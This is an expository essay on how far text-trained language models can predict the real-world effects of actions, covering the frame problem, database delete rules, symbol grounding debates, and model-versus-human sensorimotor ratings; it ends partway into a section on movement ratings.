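# How well text-trained language models represent the real-world effects of actions

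## What it takes to represent the effect of an action

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Developers train it by running it over a very large amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Nobody shows it what any word refers to. By 2026 people also use such models as agents, where the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output comes back to the model as more text. Such an agent can delete a customer's records, send money or rewrite a program, even though it learned the words for those actions mostly from how they are used with other words.

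People disagree widely about how much a system can learn from text about what an action does to the world, partly because "knowing what delete means" covers several abilities, and a system may have some without the others. It helps to specify what there is to represent before asking which of these abilities a model has.

### Words and their company

Linguists use the term "distributional hypothesis" for the idea that words used in similar contexts have related meanings. The idea is much older than current models. The crudest way to apply it is to count the words that appear within a few words of each use of a verb. Here are some invented counts for four verbs.

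| | row | file | record | backup | oven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delete | 40 | 50 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| insert | 45 | 30 | 35 | 3 | 0 |
| erase | 10 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| bake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Each line of numbers is a vector, and a vector that a program learns from contexts in this way is a distributional representation of the word. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is their cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the two words appear in the same contexts in the same proportions, and 0 means that they share no contexts. The cosine is 0.01 for "delete" and "bake", 0.93 for "delete" and "erase", and 0.95 for "delete" and "insert". The counts therefore separate database words from cooking words, but they place "delete" closer to "insert", which has the opposite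 effect on the data, than to its synonym "erase".

Word vectors learned from text alone can be poor at telling synonyms from antonyms. In *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) learned vectors from a web corpus of about 14.5 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) and tested them on 800 pairs of verbs, half synonyms and half antonyms. With a standard method, a randomly chosen synonym pair scored as more similar than a randomly chosen antonym pair about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They raised this to 81% by supplying some of the missing contrast from lists of synonyms and antonyms that people had compiled by hand for dictionaries.

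Modern models use far more information than a table like this. They compute a new vector for each word at every layer of the network, using all the earlier text in their window, which can run to many thousands of words. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for antonyms in three of these models, which were, from smallest to largest, Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Cosine similarity failed again, since synonyms and antonyms came out almost equally close. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact from a model's internal activations, to sort word pairs into synonyms, antonyms, two kinds of broader-and-narrower pair, and unrelated words. At the best layer, it recognised antonyms with an accuracy of 0.68 in Pythia, 0.73 in GPT-2 and 0.98 in Llama. At least the largest model therefore encoded the opposition, even though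 cosine similarity did not reveal it.

That finding answers the simplest objection to learning from text, that opposites must become indistinguishable, but it shows little about whether models represent effects. Diera and Scherp claim only that a classifier can read the relation, not that the model's output depends on it. Antonymy is also a relation between words. Reinserting a deleted row doesn't undo the deletion if the deletion also removed forty other rows, but someone who knew only that "insert" is the opposite of "delete" might conclude that it does.

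### States and transitions

What the word relation lacks is a before and an after. Call the facts that hold in an environment at one moment its state, and the change from one state to the next that an action brings about a transition. Then the effect of an action is a function:

next state = T(state, action)

T is the transition function, and anything that computes it is a world model, whether a separate program or an ability of the language model itself. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, uses nearly the same definition, except that the world model must output text, such as the page that appears after a click or the terminal output after a command.

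Does training on text teach T? Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, doubt that it does so reliably. Their argument starts from what training maximises, which is the sum over a text of

log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Neither a state nor an action appears in that formula. Text is also a partial and lossy record of states, because many different states can give rise to the same sentence. "I deleted the photos" fits a full recycle bin and it fits a wiped disk, and a million more sentences of that sort won't settle which. Alaswad and colleagues accept that models do pick up some facts about states. Their complaint is that nothing in the objective forces those facts to stay consistent as actions change them.

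Zhu (2026) gives a good reply in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Much writing describes actions together with their consequences, and when the consequence comes next in the text, predicting the text means predicting the effect. Suppose a log on the web contains a command that removes notes.txt, followed by a directory listing without notes.txt. A model trained on that log gets a labeled example of T.

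Both points seem partly right, so the question is empirical. Text should teach transitions well where writers record what happened next, as in computer logs, and badly where they leave it out because everyone knows it. Alaswad and colleagues ran an experiment with a game whose rules they wrote in plain English. Agents that learned to play inside a program version of those rules won about 79% of their games, while language models playing from text won 11%. But the winning agents had trained on that game, so the gap combines the benefits of an explicit state and of practice.

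A transition function has to include more than the change named by an action's verb. When someone opens a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is open. If a cup is underneath, it fills, which is an indirect effect, a change that follows from the action but that the verb doesn't name. Both effects depend on preconditions, the things that must be true for an action to have its usual effect. For example, the water company must not have shut off the main, the pipe must not be frozen, and the handle must still turn the valve. One could keep adding preconditions indefinitely, a difficulty AI researchers call the qualification problem. The corresponding difficulty with indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

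### What an action leaves alone

A transition function must also correctly represent what an action leaves unchanged. This is the frame problem, which was surprisingly difficult for the logic-based AI of earlier decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: an object has a given colour after you paint it that colour, and it is at a given place after you move it there. Suppose you paint a red object in the house blue, then move it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

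One can write down the missing rules, such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But M actions and N properties require nearly M × N of these rules, which is close to 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 properties.

The solution is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions (for example, moving an object changes its color if it lands in a pot of paint), so researchers built logics in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. The encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved, but it is still hard to know when the default fails. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, the room's temperature and the teapot's position stay the same, but a spoon resting in the cup moves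 too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that one cannot say in advance which facts might matter in this way.

A language model doesn't need a list of axioms to track what an action changes, but it can still miss a change. Li and colleagues describe building a predictor for an agent that outputs either the whole next state or only the change. A web page can run to thousands of tokens, while a typical click alters a handful of elements, so predicting only the change takes far fewer tokens. This method also treats anything the prediction omits as unchanged. If a prediction omits that a spoon has left the cupboard, every later prediction starts with the spoon still there. One team in the survey found that short descriptions of changes worked well for choosing the next action or two but degraded fastest as plans grew longer. Accumulating omissions would produce this pattern, though the survey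 does not establish that they are the cause.

### Delete, transfer, modify

Moving a file to the recycle bin takes it out of its folder but leaves its contents on the disk, along with a record of where it came from. This frees no disk space, and a restore command brings the file back. Deleting the file outright removes its name and frees its space for other data, and normally no ordinary command can bring it back. That makes the deletion irreversible, which means that no available action can restore what was lost. Reversibility depends on the state as well as the command, because a backup made last night could reduce the loss from a year's work to a day's.

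Databases are stranger. Rows in one table often refer to rows in another, and IBM's *Using the ON DELETE CASCADE Option* gives the example of a parent table listing all candies and a child table listing the hard ones. Suppose that candy number 3 is a hard candy and somebody deletes its row from the parent table. What follows depends on a delete rule that the designer of the tables chose beforehand. SAP's *DELETE Rule (delete_rule)* sets out the options for its own database, and applied to the candies they work like this:

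| Delete rule | Row for candy 3 in the parent table | Row for candy 3 in the child table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none, or RESTRICT | stays, and the command fails | stays |
| CASCADE | goes | goes |
| SET NULL | goes | stays, with an empty reference |
| SET DEFAULT | goes | stays, with a preset value as its reference |

The command has the same wording every time. In the first line of the table, an unmet precondition stops it. Under CASCADE, it has the indirect effect of deleting child rows, which aren't named in the command. If those rows have child rows of their own, the deletion can continue into tables the user has never opened.

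**Transfer.** Anna has 100 euros in her account and Ben has 20. If she transfers 30 to him, she has 70, he has 50, and the total is still 120. The preconditions are that Ben's account exists and that Anna's balance or overdraft covers the sum. An indirect effect might be that her rent payment bounces the next day. If Anna instead transfers a photograph to Ben's computer, this usually makes a copy, so Ben gains a file and Anna loses nothing. If Ben's folder already holds a file of the same name, the copy may replace it, and Ben's old file is lost. A predictor that treated files like money would wrongly predict that Anna no longer has the photograph, and treating money like files would be a worse error, since it would predict that Anna keeps the 30 euros Ben received.

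Modifying a file can mean editing it in place or editing a copy, and the two have different effects. For example, a program might read its settings from a file, including one that makes it wait 10 seconds for a reply. Changing the 10 to 30 in place erases the old value unless something kept a history, and the program will wait longer the next time it reads the file. Making the change in a copy leaves the original at 10, so the program behaves as before. Editing a copy is suitable for a cautious trial, but if the goal was to make the program wait longer, it fails even though every step runs without an error.

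The same verb names different transitions in different environments. Zhu's notation reflects this by making the environment a third input to the transition, alongside the state and the action. Li and colleagues sort environments by whether physical regularities, software, human behaviour or formal rules govern them. The verb "transfer" can be used in all four, for moving water between jugs, files between servers, a caller to a colleague, or counters between piles in a puzzle.

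A model can often infer the environment from the surrounding text. For example, a Unix command for removing files implies that no recycle bin is involved. But a database's delete rule is set in a table definition, which may not appear in the text the model receives. In that case, even a model that perfectly understood the word "delete" and the database language couldn't determine the outcome without looking up the rule. Some mistakes that look like a misunderstanding of "delete" are therefore due to missing information about the environment.

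### Experience, prediction and use

People who say that a model understands an action may mean that it matches human knowledge of how the action feels. For example, pushing a stalled car takes the legs and the back and is hard on the palms. Researchers can ask a model to rate words on the body parts and sensations involved, then compare its ratings with people's. A model could do badly on this test and still administer a database competently, because the feel of pressing a key to delete a row has little to do with what the deletion does.

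They may also mean prediction, in which the model takes a state and an action and produces the next state, including indirect effects and keeping unchanged facts the same. The candy tables and the spoon both require this.

Or they may mean that the model uses the prediction when it chooses what to do. A model can predict correctly and still fail to do this. An agent might answer correctly, if asked, that deleting candy 3 will also delete the linked row, but delete candy 3 anyway while tidying up because nothing prompted it to consider the effect. In Zhu's framework, choosing an action means predicting an action from the situation and the task, while a transition model predicts a result from a situation and an action. These are different conditional probabilities, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other. Li and colleagues think that many current agents are largely reactive, choosing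 the next action directly from what they observe without an explicit model of how the environment changes.

Grounding is the connection between a word and the things in the world it is about. Whether any of these three abilities amounts to grounding is a philosophical question with its own literature, but researchers can measure the abilities without answering it.

### What "text-trained" means in 2026

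A text-trained model is a language model whose knowledge comes mainly from predicting the next piece of text. The three models that Diera and Scherp probed fit this definition, but the leading models of 2026 fit it less well. They also start with text prediction, but developers then add, as Zhu describes, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Many also train on images. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model issues a command, a computer runs it and returns the real output, and the reward depends on whether the task was done correctly. A model that has lost the reward in thousands of practice runs for removing the wrong file has learned from the consequences of its own actions, as well as from what people have written about theirs.

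How a model was trained affects what one can conclude from its results. If a model trained only on text predicts an effect correctly, text was enough to learn that effect. If a 2026 agent does so, the ability might come from text, images or practice with tools, and developers rarely publish enough to tell which. A small text-only model's failure is weak evidence about current agents, but if an agent still gets the effect wrong after training on images and tool use, the failure can't be explained by text-only training.

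## The symbol grounding argument of Harnad and of Bender and Koller

Some philosophers, psychologists and linguists argue that no amount of text could connect a word with the thing it refers to. If they are right, it may seem to follow that text could not teach a model what deleting a file does, and that a model that appears to know is only repeating people who do. Two well-known versions of the argument are Harnad's from 1990, about programs that follow explicit rules, and Bender and Koller's from 2020, about language models.

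### Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 many cognitive scientists thought that the mind worked like a program that manipulates symbols. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued against them. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. A symbol system combines tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, by explicit rules, and the rules respond to the shapes of the tokens, never to their meanings.
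2. People can interpret the tokens as standing for things, but this meaning is in people's heads, as the meaning of a book is.
3. Connecting a symbol to more symbols, as a definition does, gives it no meaning if none of the others has any.
4. A person's thoughts mean something without anyone else to interpret them.

So thinking can't be symbol manipulation alone. For a system's symbols to have meaning of their own, something other than symbols must connect some of them to the world.

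The philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a program's rules by hand, without understanding a word. Harnad concludes from this "Chinese room" that a system could give all the right answers even if its symbols meant something only to the people who read them.

Harnad uses the example of a dictionary to argue that symbols can't get their meaning from other symbols. Suppose you want to learn Chinese and all you have is a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every word you look up leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad thinks it would be difficult to learn Chinese this way as a second language. People have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, but they already had a first language and knew a lot about the world. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and that a program that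 has only symbols is in this position.

Harnad's remedy was to ground a basic vocabulary in the senses and build the rest from it. On this view, text can teach new meanings, but only to someone who already knows some. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can use the description "horse with stripes" to identify a zebra the first time they see one. Similarly, a person who had removed things, and knew what it was for something to be gone for good, could learn "delete" from a sentence.

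Harnad didn't aim the argument at neural networks, which he held weren't symbol systems because their connections don't combine according to a syntax that can be interpreted systematically. He proposed using them to link names to what the senses pick up. But the networks he had in mind would take in images of horses, while a text-trained model takes in the word "horse" surrounded by other words, so the worry about going from symbol to symbol applies to it with little change. In a 2023 blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad applied the argument to ChatGPT. He gave no weight to the model's use of vectors, since vector algebra is itself symbol manipulation. In his view, ChatGPT lacks the ability to recognise a horse.

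The dictionary example is persuasive about meaning, but it is a poor guide to what a text-trained model can do. After years of studying the Chinese dictionary, a person could probably predict much of the definition of a word they had never looked up, without knowing what any of it was about. None of the four premises rules this out. A dictionary is also unrepresentative of text, because its entries mostly describe what things are and rarely what happened after someone did something.

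### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

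M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to convey. M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use e to convey i, and understanding e means working out i. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Intents can also concern what Bender and Koller call abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems, so the argument also covers words like "transfer" and "delete".

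Bender and Koller argue that a model can't learn M from its training data, because M pairs expressions with intents and the data contain only expressions. Similarly, you couldn't work out who danced with whom from a list of everyone who attended a dance, however long the list was. They make the same claim about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across its uses.

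Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict accurately how B will respond to A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A itself.

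The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept that, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

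The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that a learner which has only form will eventually give itself away. The prediction has held up badly for these examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, noted that language models already gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. The models had read a great many instructions for building things, while the octopus had heard only two people chatting, but Bender and Koller can't appeal to that difference because they held that the amount of form doesn't matter. They argued that people always have new things to talk about, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. That's true of a learner that only memorises, but one that generalises wouldn't need to, just as a child who has learned to add doesn't need to memorise an answer for every pair of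 numbers.

In Bender and Koller's defense, instructions for building a catapult can read well and still produce one that breaks on first use, which nobody discovers until someone builds it. They also allowed that a system that has not learned meaning might score highly on tests that don't demand perfection.

Bender and Koller also discussed systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. If such a system became as accurate as one trained on translations, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent, and they could say the same about advice on bears. But it means that no particular success by a model would refute their claim about meaning, so we can't use it to predict which tasks models will succeed at.

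Bender and Koller also cite evidence that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that toddlers learn names for things best when an adult is attending to the same thing. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't show that a system that reads far more than any child could must learn the same way.

### Java without running it

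Bender and Koller's most relevant example for the effects of actions is a programming language. They imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so they test the model by asking it to execute a program and give the correct output. They admit that the test is ridiculous, which is their point. The model would fail because nothing in its training recorded what programs do.

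In this example, meaning and effect are the same thing. A function from inputs to outputs is very close to a transition function, with the input as the state and the program as the action. If a model couldn't learn the meaning of Java in this sense, it couldn't predict what Java programs do, and we can test whether it makes those predictions correctly.

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that real code does contain a record of inputs and outputs, contrary to the premise. Programmers write unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the right result. For example, a test might state that add(3, 4) must equal 7. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

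It's hard to see why it would need that. A model trained on text has to predict the 7 like any other token, and it will predict the results of new tests more reliably if it adds the numbers internally. It doesn't need to know that the line is a test. The same applies to logs that show a command followed by its result. Researchers have since studied what models learn from training on programs.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies mathematically how much such lines could teach a perfect learner. The learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary source that always answers truthfully, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It may ask any finite number of questions before producing a representation of each expression. A fixed program that can't ask the oracle anything must then use those representations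 to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

Merrill and colleagues prove that the task is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic. They call this condition strong transparency. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all expressions in a fixed order, uses the oracle to compare each one with it, and stops at the first that is equal. If the order begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, then "2 + 2", "1 + 3" and "4" all get the representation "4", and the fixed program only has to check whether two representations match.

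A variable's value in a program, by contrast, depends on where the variable appears. Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of languages with this feature for which no learner can succeed. The learner must stop after finitely many queries, so two expressions can agree in every context it tested and differ in one it didn't.

The proof gives Bender and Koller only limited support, because it counts a single error in a single context as failure, whereas a useful predictor only has to be right in the cases that come up. On the other hand, the learner in the proof has advantages over a language model, which can't choose its questions and reads some code that is wrong. Equality is also only part of meaning, since a learner could establish that "2 + 2" equals "4" without any idea that either had to do with two pairs of socks. The proof therefore doesn't establish how often a text-trained model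 will mispredict a real program, but it does suggest that errors are likely with expressions whose effect depends on context, such as a command to delete a row from a database whose delete rule is set elsewhere.

### Roles and inherited reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of meaning doesn't involve anything outside language. On their account, a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. For example, the role of "delete" includes that the file will no longer open, that its name disappears from the folder and that a backup can bring it back. They hold that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in this sense, but that settling the question requires examining how a model's internal states relate to each other, not just its training data or objective.

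One worry is that roles don't determine what words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many networks of representations could each be coherent, so something has to explain why one of them is about our world. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout a language, along with every other word whose use depends on the difference. The relations between words would stay the same, but anyone following directions that used "left" or "right" would turn the wrong way.

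Still, the structure that models learn from text seems to match that of the world in places. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed the language model GPT-3 some colour names paired with the codes that computers use to display those colours. GPT-3 then gave good codes for names that weren't among the examples. It had apparently already learned how colours relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to match those relations to the codes.

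Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that reference needs a link to the world but think that text may supply it. They draw on a philosophical tradition according to which what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on other people. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he got it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. The text a model trains on also traces back to people who dealt with elms, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this connection may be enough for the model's words to refer too.

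I think the weak point here is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers. If the wind happened to scratch "elm" in the sand, the marks wouldn't refer to anything.

Those who hold that speakers must intend to use a word as others use it will ask whether a model can intend anything. But if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a word can refer to something even when its user knows little about that thing. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms, although he could not have identified one. A model's word "delete" could likewise refer to deletion even if the model were wrong about what deletion does.

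### What grounds a vector

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière give a more detailed account of how a model's internal states could be about things. They distinguish five relations that people call grounding. A representation can be linked to the thing it is about, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the link to the thing itself, which they call referential grounding, answers Harnad's question, because the others connect representations to more representations. They think Harnad's own solution has the same problem, because an inner image of a horse is also a representation, and something has to make it an image of horses.

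The 2026 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* sets two conditions for referential grounding. The internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history of selection must have given the state that function. The second condition is meant to make error possible. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system to detect edges, so it is an error when they fire without an edge. Smoke from a machine at a concert is not an error, because smoke was never selected to indicate fire.

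In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model could meet both conditions. People who live in the world write the text, so it carries information about the world, much as books and instruments carry information about quarks to people who will never see one. Developers then fine-tune chatbots partly for factual accuracy, which preserves internal states that help produce true answers. More tentatively, they argue that text prediction alone could be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where a model predicts legal moves better if it keeps track of the board.

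If this is right, images and a body aren't necessary, because a text-trained model can meet both conditions without them. To show that they aren't sufficient either, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person ever senses and every movement they make. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a network trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds. It would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But like a language model, it would be predicting data that other people had produced by dealing with the world. Attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands isn't enough either, because grounding depends on whether training selected the model's internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour.

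They concede, though, that this imaginary network would have a wealth of information about how human action affects the world, much of which is presumably missing from text. They treat the difference as one of degree. For someone who wants to know whether a model can predict effects, that difference matters more than whether either system's representations refer.

In a comment under the blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that meaning still enters such a system from outside, through the people who write the training text, set the training targets and interpret the outputs. The objection has some force when people decide which answers are accurate. It has less when the reward depends on whether a program passes its tests, because the model is then shaped by whether the program works, even if people chose the tests.

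### Grounding at second hand

Harnad replied in 2023 that Coelho Mollo and Millière had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. He agrees that people ground most words indirectly, through other words. He and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to learn every other word in a dictionary through definitions. But those 1,000 must be grounded directly, which for him means being able to recognise and manipulate the things they refer to. A person blind from birth can learn a lot about colour from what sighted people say, because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. Harnad argues that ChatGPT has grounded no words directly, so it can't ground others through definitions.

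In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2024) still holds that ChatGPT doesn't understand, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding. But he distinguishes what a system can do from what it feels like to understand, and concedes that GPT-4 can do an astounding amount. He says nobody understands how it does this, and tentatively suggests that language at a very large scale contains regularities that partly make up for the missing grounding. His standard for a grounded system is a robot that can match people both in conversation and in dealing with the physical world.

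It's unclear how this standard applies to words for things inside a computer. An agent that lists a folder, finds the right file and deletes it has in some sense recognised and manipulated what the word "file" refers to. Harnad would probably not count this, since he wants a direct analog connection to things in the world. But experience with physical objects such as apples doesn't seem to help much in predicting what will happen to the file.

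The philosopher Luciano Floridi and two colleagues take a position between Harnad and his critics. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models don't solve the symbol grounding problem but circumvent it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person consults reliable content and interprets it. A model receives a prompt and produces text, which a person then interprets. For a person in situation h, the model's answer is sound if

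P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

that is, if every claim in the model's answer is one that an ideally well-informed person could have drawn from the content. A claim outside that set is a hallucination. People also have direct experience of the world, and the model's route contains nothing like it.

Suppose that, according to the database manual, deleting candy 3 also deletes a linked row. By Floridi and colleagues' definition, a model that answers "it stays" has hallucinated, even if the manual is out of date and the row really does stay. They therefore measure agreement with what people could conclude from reliable content. That's often a good stand-in for predicting the world correctly, but not when the question is about the contents of a particular laptop this afternoon, which nobody has written about. Answering that question requires looking at the laptop. An agent does this when it runs a command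 and reads the output, but the simple route from prompt to answer leaves this step out.

They also argue that hallucinations are intrinsic to how language models work. That may be true, but unavoidable errors can still be rare, and the argument includes no estimate of how often hallucinations occur.

### Reference and prediction

Harnad and Bender and Koller might be right that a model's words refer to nothing, but it wouldn't follow that the model can't predict the effects of actions.

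Bender and Koller's octopus could instead tap a cable between an office worker and a file server. It would read the commands going one way and the listings and error messages coming back. After a few million of these, it would have learned that a name following the removal command will be missing from the next listing, unless the last listing marked the file as protected, in which case the server returns an error. It would never have seen a disk or an office, and it wouldn't know that the signals are about files. By Bender and Koller's definition, it would understand none of them. But if it cut the cable, it could still send the worker the listing that the server would have sent, even for file names it had never encountered.

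One can put this more generally. Let s(x) be the text that describes a state x, let a be the text of a command, and let T be the transition function. To predict the effect in text is to compute

(s(x), a) → s(T(x, a))

This is a function from text to text if any two states with the same description lead to results with the same description. Computing it doesn't require knowing what s(x) describes. The condition fails when, for example, the description leaves out a database's delete rule. In that case, even an administrator who knows what the words refer to can't reliably predict the result from the description alone.

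Such a function can exist without a model having learned it. Whether a model has learned it depends on how many examples of commands and their results people have written down, and on whether the model generalizes to new cases or has only memorized the examples. Both are empirical questions. One can test generalization by giving the model a state it hasn't seen, with file names nobody has used, and comparing its prediction with what the computer does.

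The grounding argument is more useful as a guide to where text might fall short. Hardly anyone writes down how far a wet mattress sags when two people lift it by the ends, or which corner slips first. Someone who has carried one knows this, but a model would have to infer it from text about water, weight and mattresses.

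## Human and model ratings of how words relate to the senses and the body

Psychologists have asked people to rate tens of thousands of words by how strongly they experience what each word refers to through the senses and by moving parts of the body. Language models can answer the same questions, so researchers can compare their ratings with people's. These ratings concern how an action feels, so the comparison doesn't test how well models represent what the action changes.

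### The Lancaster and Glasgow norms

For the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 on eleven dimensions. Six are senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensation inside the body). The other five are movements of the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso.

Lancaster University's *An open book*, a web page presenting the norms, describes a way to combine a word's eleven ratings into one score:

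strength = (x₁³ + x₂³ + … + x₁₁³)^(1/3)

A verb rated 5 for the foot and 0 for everything else scores 5, while a verb rated 1 on all eleven dimensions scores about 2.2. The ratings also help predict how quickly and accurately people recognise a string of letters as a word. This suggests the ratings capture something about how people process words, and aren't just opinions people make up when asked.

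The Glasgow Norms contain ratings of 5,553 words by 829 people on qualities that don't refer to any particular sense or body part. These qualities include how good or bad a thing is (valence), how exciting it is (arousal), how large it is, and how easy it is to imagine.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models with both sets of ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained mainly on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. For the senses and movement, the researchers used the 4,442 words that appear in both norms, and for the rest they used seven of the Glasgow dimensions.

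Xu and colleagues gave the models nearly the same instructions that people had received. When the Lancaster instructions asked how much "you" experience a word, ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. A model can answer that question by reporting what people say, which means a good score wouldn't show that it had anything like the experience.

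### How closely the models agreed with people

Xu and colleagues mostly used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the words by average human rating with their order by the model's rating. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0.

For valence, the correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Correlations were lower for bodily dimensions. In an earlier version of the study that tested only these two models, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation for foot or leg movement was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

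People also disagree with each other, so a low correlation might mean only that the question has no settled answer. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues compared single runs of each model with single people, and asked whether a model resembled a person less than another person did. Here is the number of dimensions on which they found no credible evidence that it did:

| | Outside the senses | Senses | Movement |
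| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The drop from the first column to the third is probably real. The Glasgow comparison used 22,730 pairs of people, compared with 105 for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement. Differences are harder to detect in small samples, so models should have passed more easily on the senses and movement, but they passed less often.

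But a model can pass this test without closely matching average human ratings. Suppose each person's ratings are a shared opinion plus independent noise, and two people's ratings correlate at r. Then one person's ratings correlate with the shared opinion at √r, and a model that correlates with the shared opinion at q correlates with a person at q√r. So the model does as well as a second person once q reaches √r. If r is 0.36, a q of 0.6 is enough. This is how GPT-4's ratings for the hand and arm could correlate at only 0.66 with average human ratings and still agree with individuals' ratings better than those agreed with each other.

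### Comparing distances between words

A model's ratings might be roughly right on each dimension but still misrepresent which words are similar overall. Xu and colleagues checked for this with representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between words. Here are invented ratings for three verbs.

| | Foot (person) | Hand (person) | Foot (model) | Hand (model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
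| kick | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| run | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| type | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The first step is to treat each verb's ratings as a point and calculate the straight-line distance between every two verbs. For the person, the distances are 1.0 between "kick" and "run", 5.8 between "run" and "type", and 6.4 between "kick" and "type". For the model, they are 3.0, 5.0 and 3.2. The next step is to rank the distances in each set and calculate the correlation between the ranks. In both sets "kick" and "run" are closest together, but the other two pairs swap places, so the correlation is 0.5. Xu and colleagues did this with all the dimensions in a domain, after putting them on a common scale, and with at least 50 words for each person.

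For the two OpenAI models, the correlation with human ratings was about 0.02 lower for the senses and about 0.21 lower for movement than for ratings that involve neither. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

### Why movement came out worst

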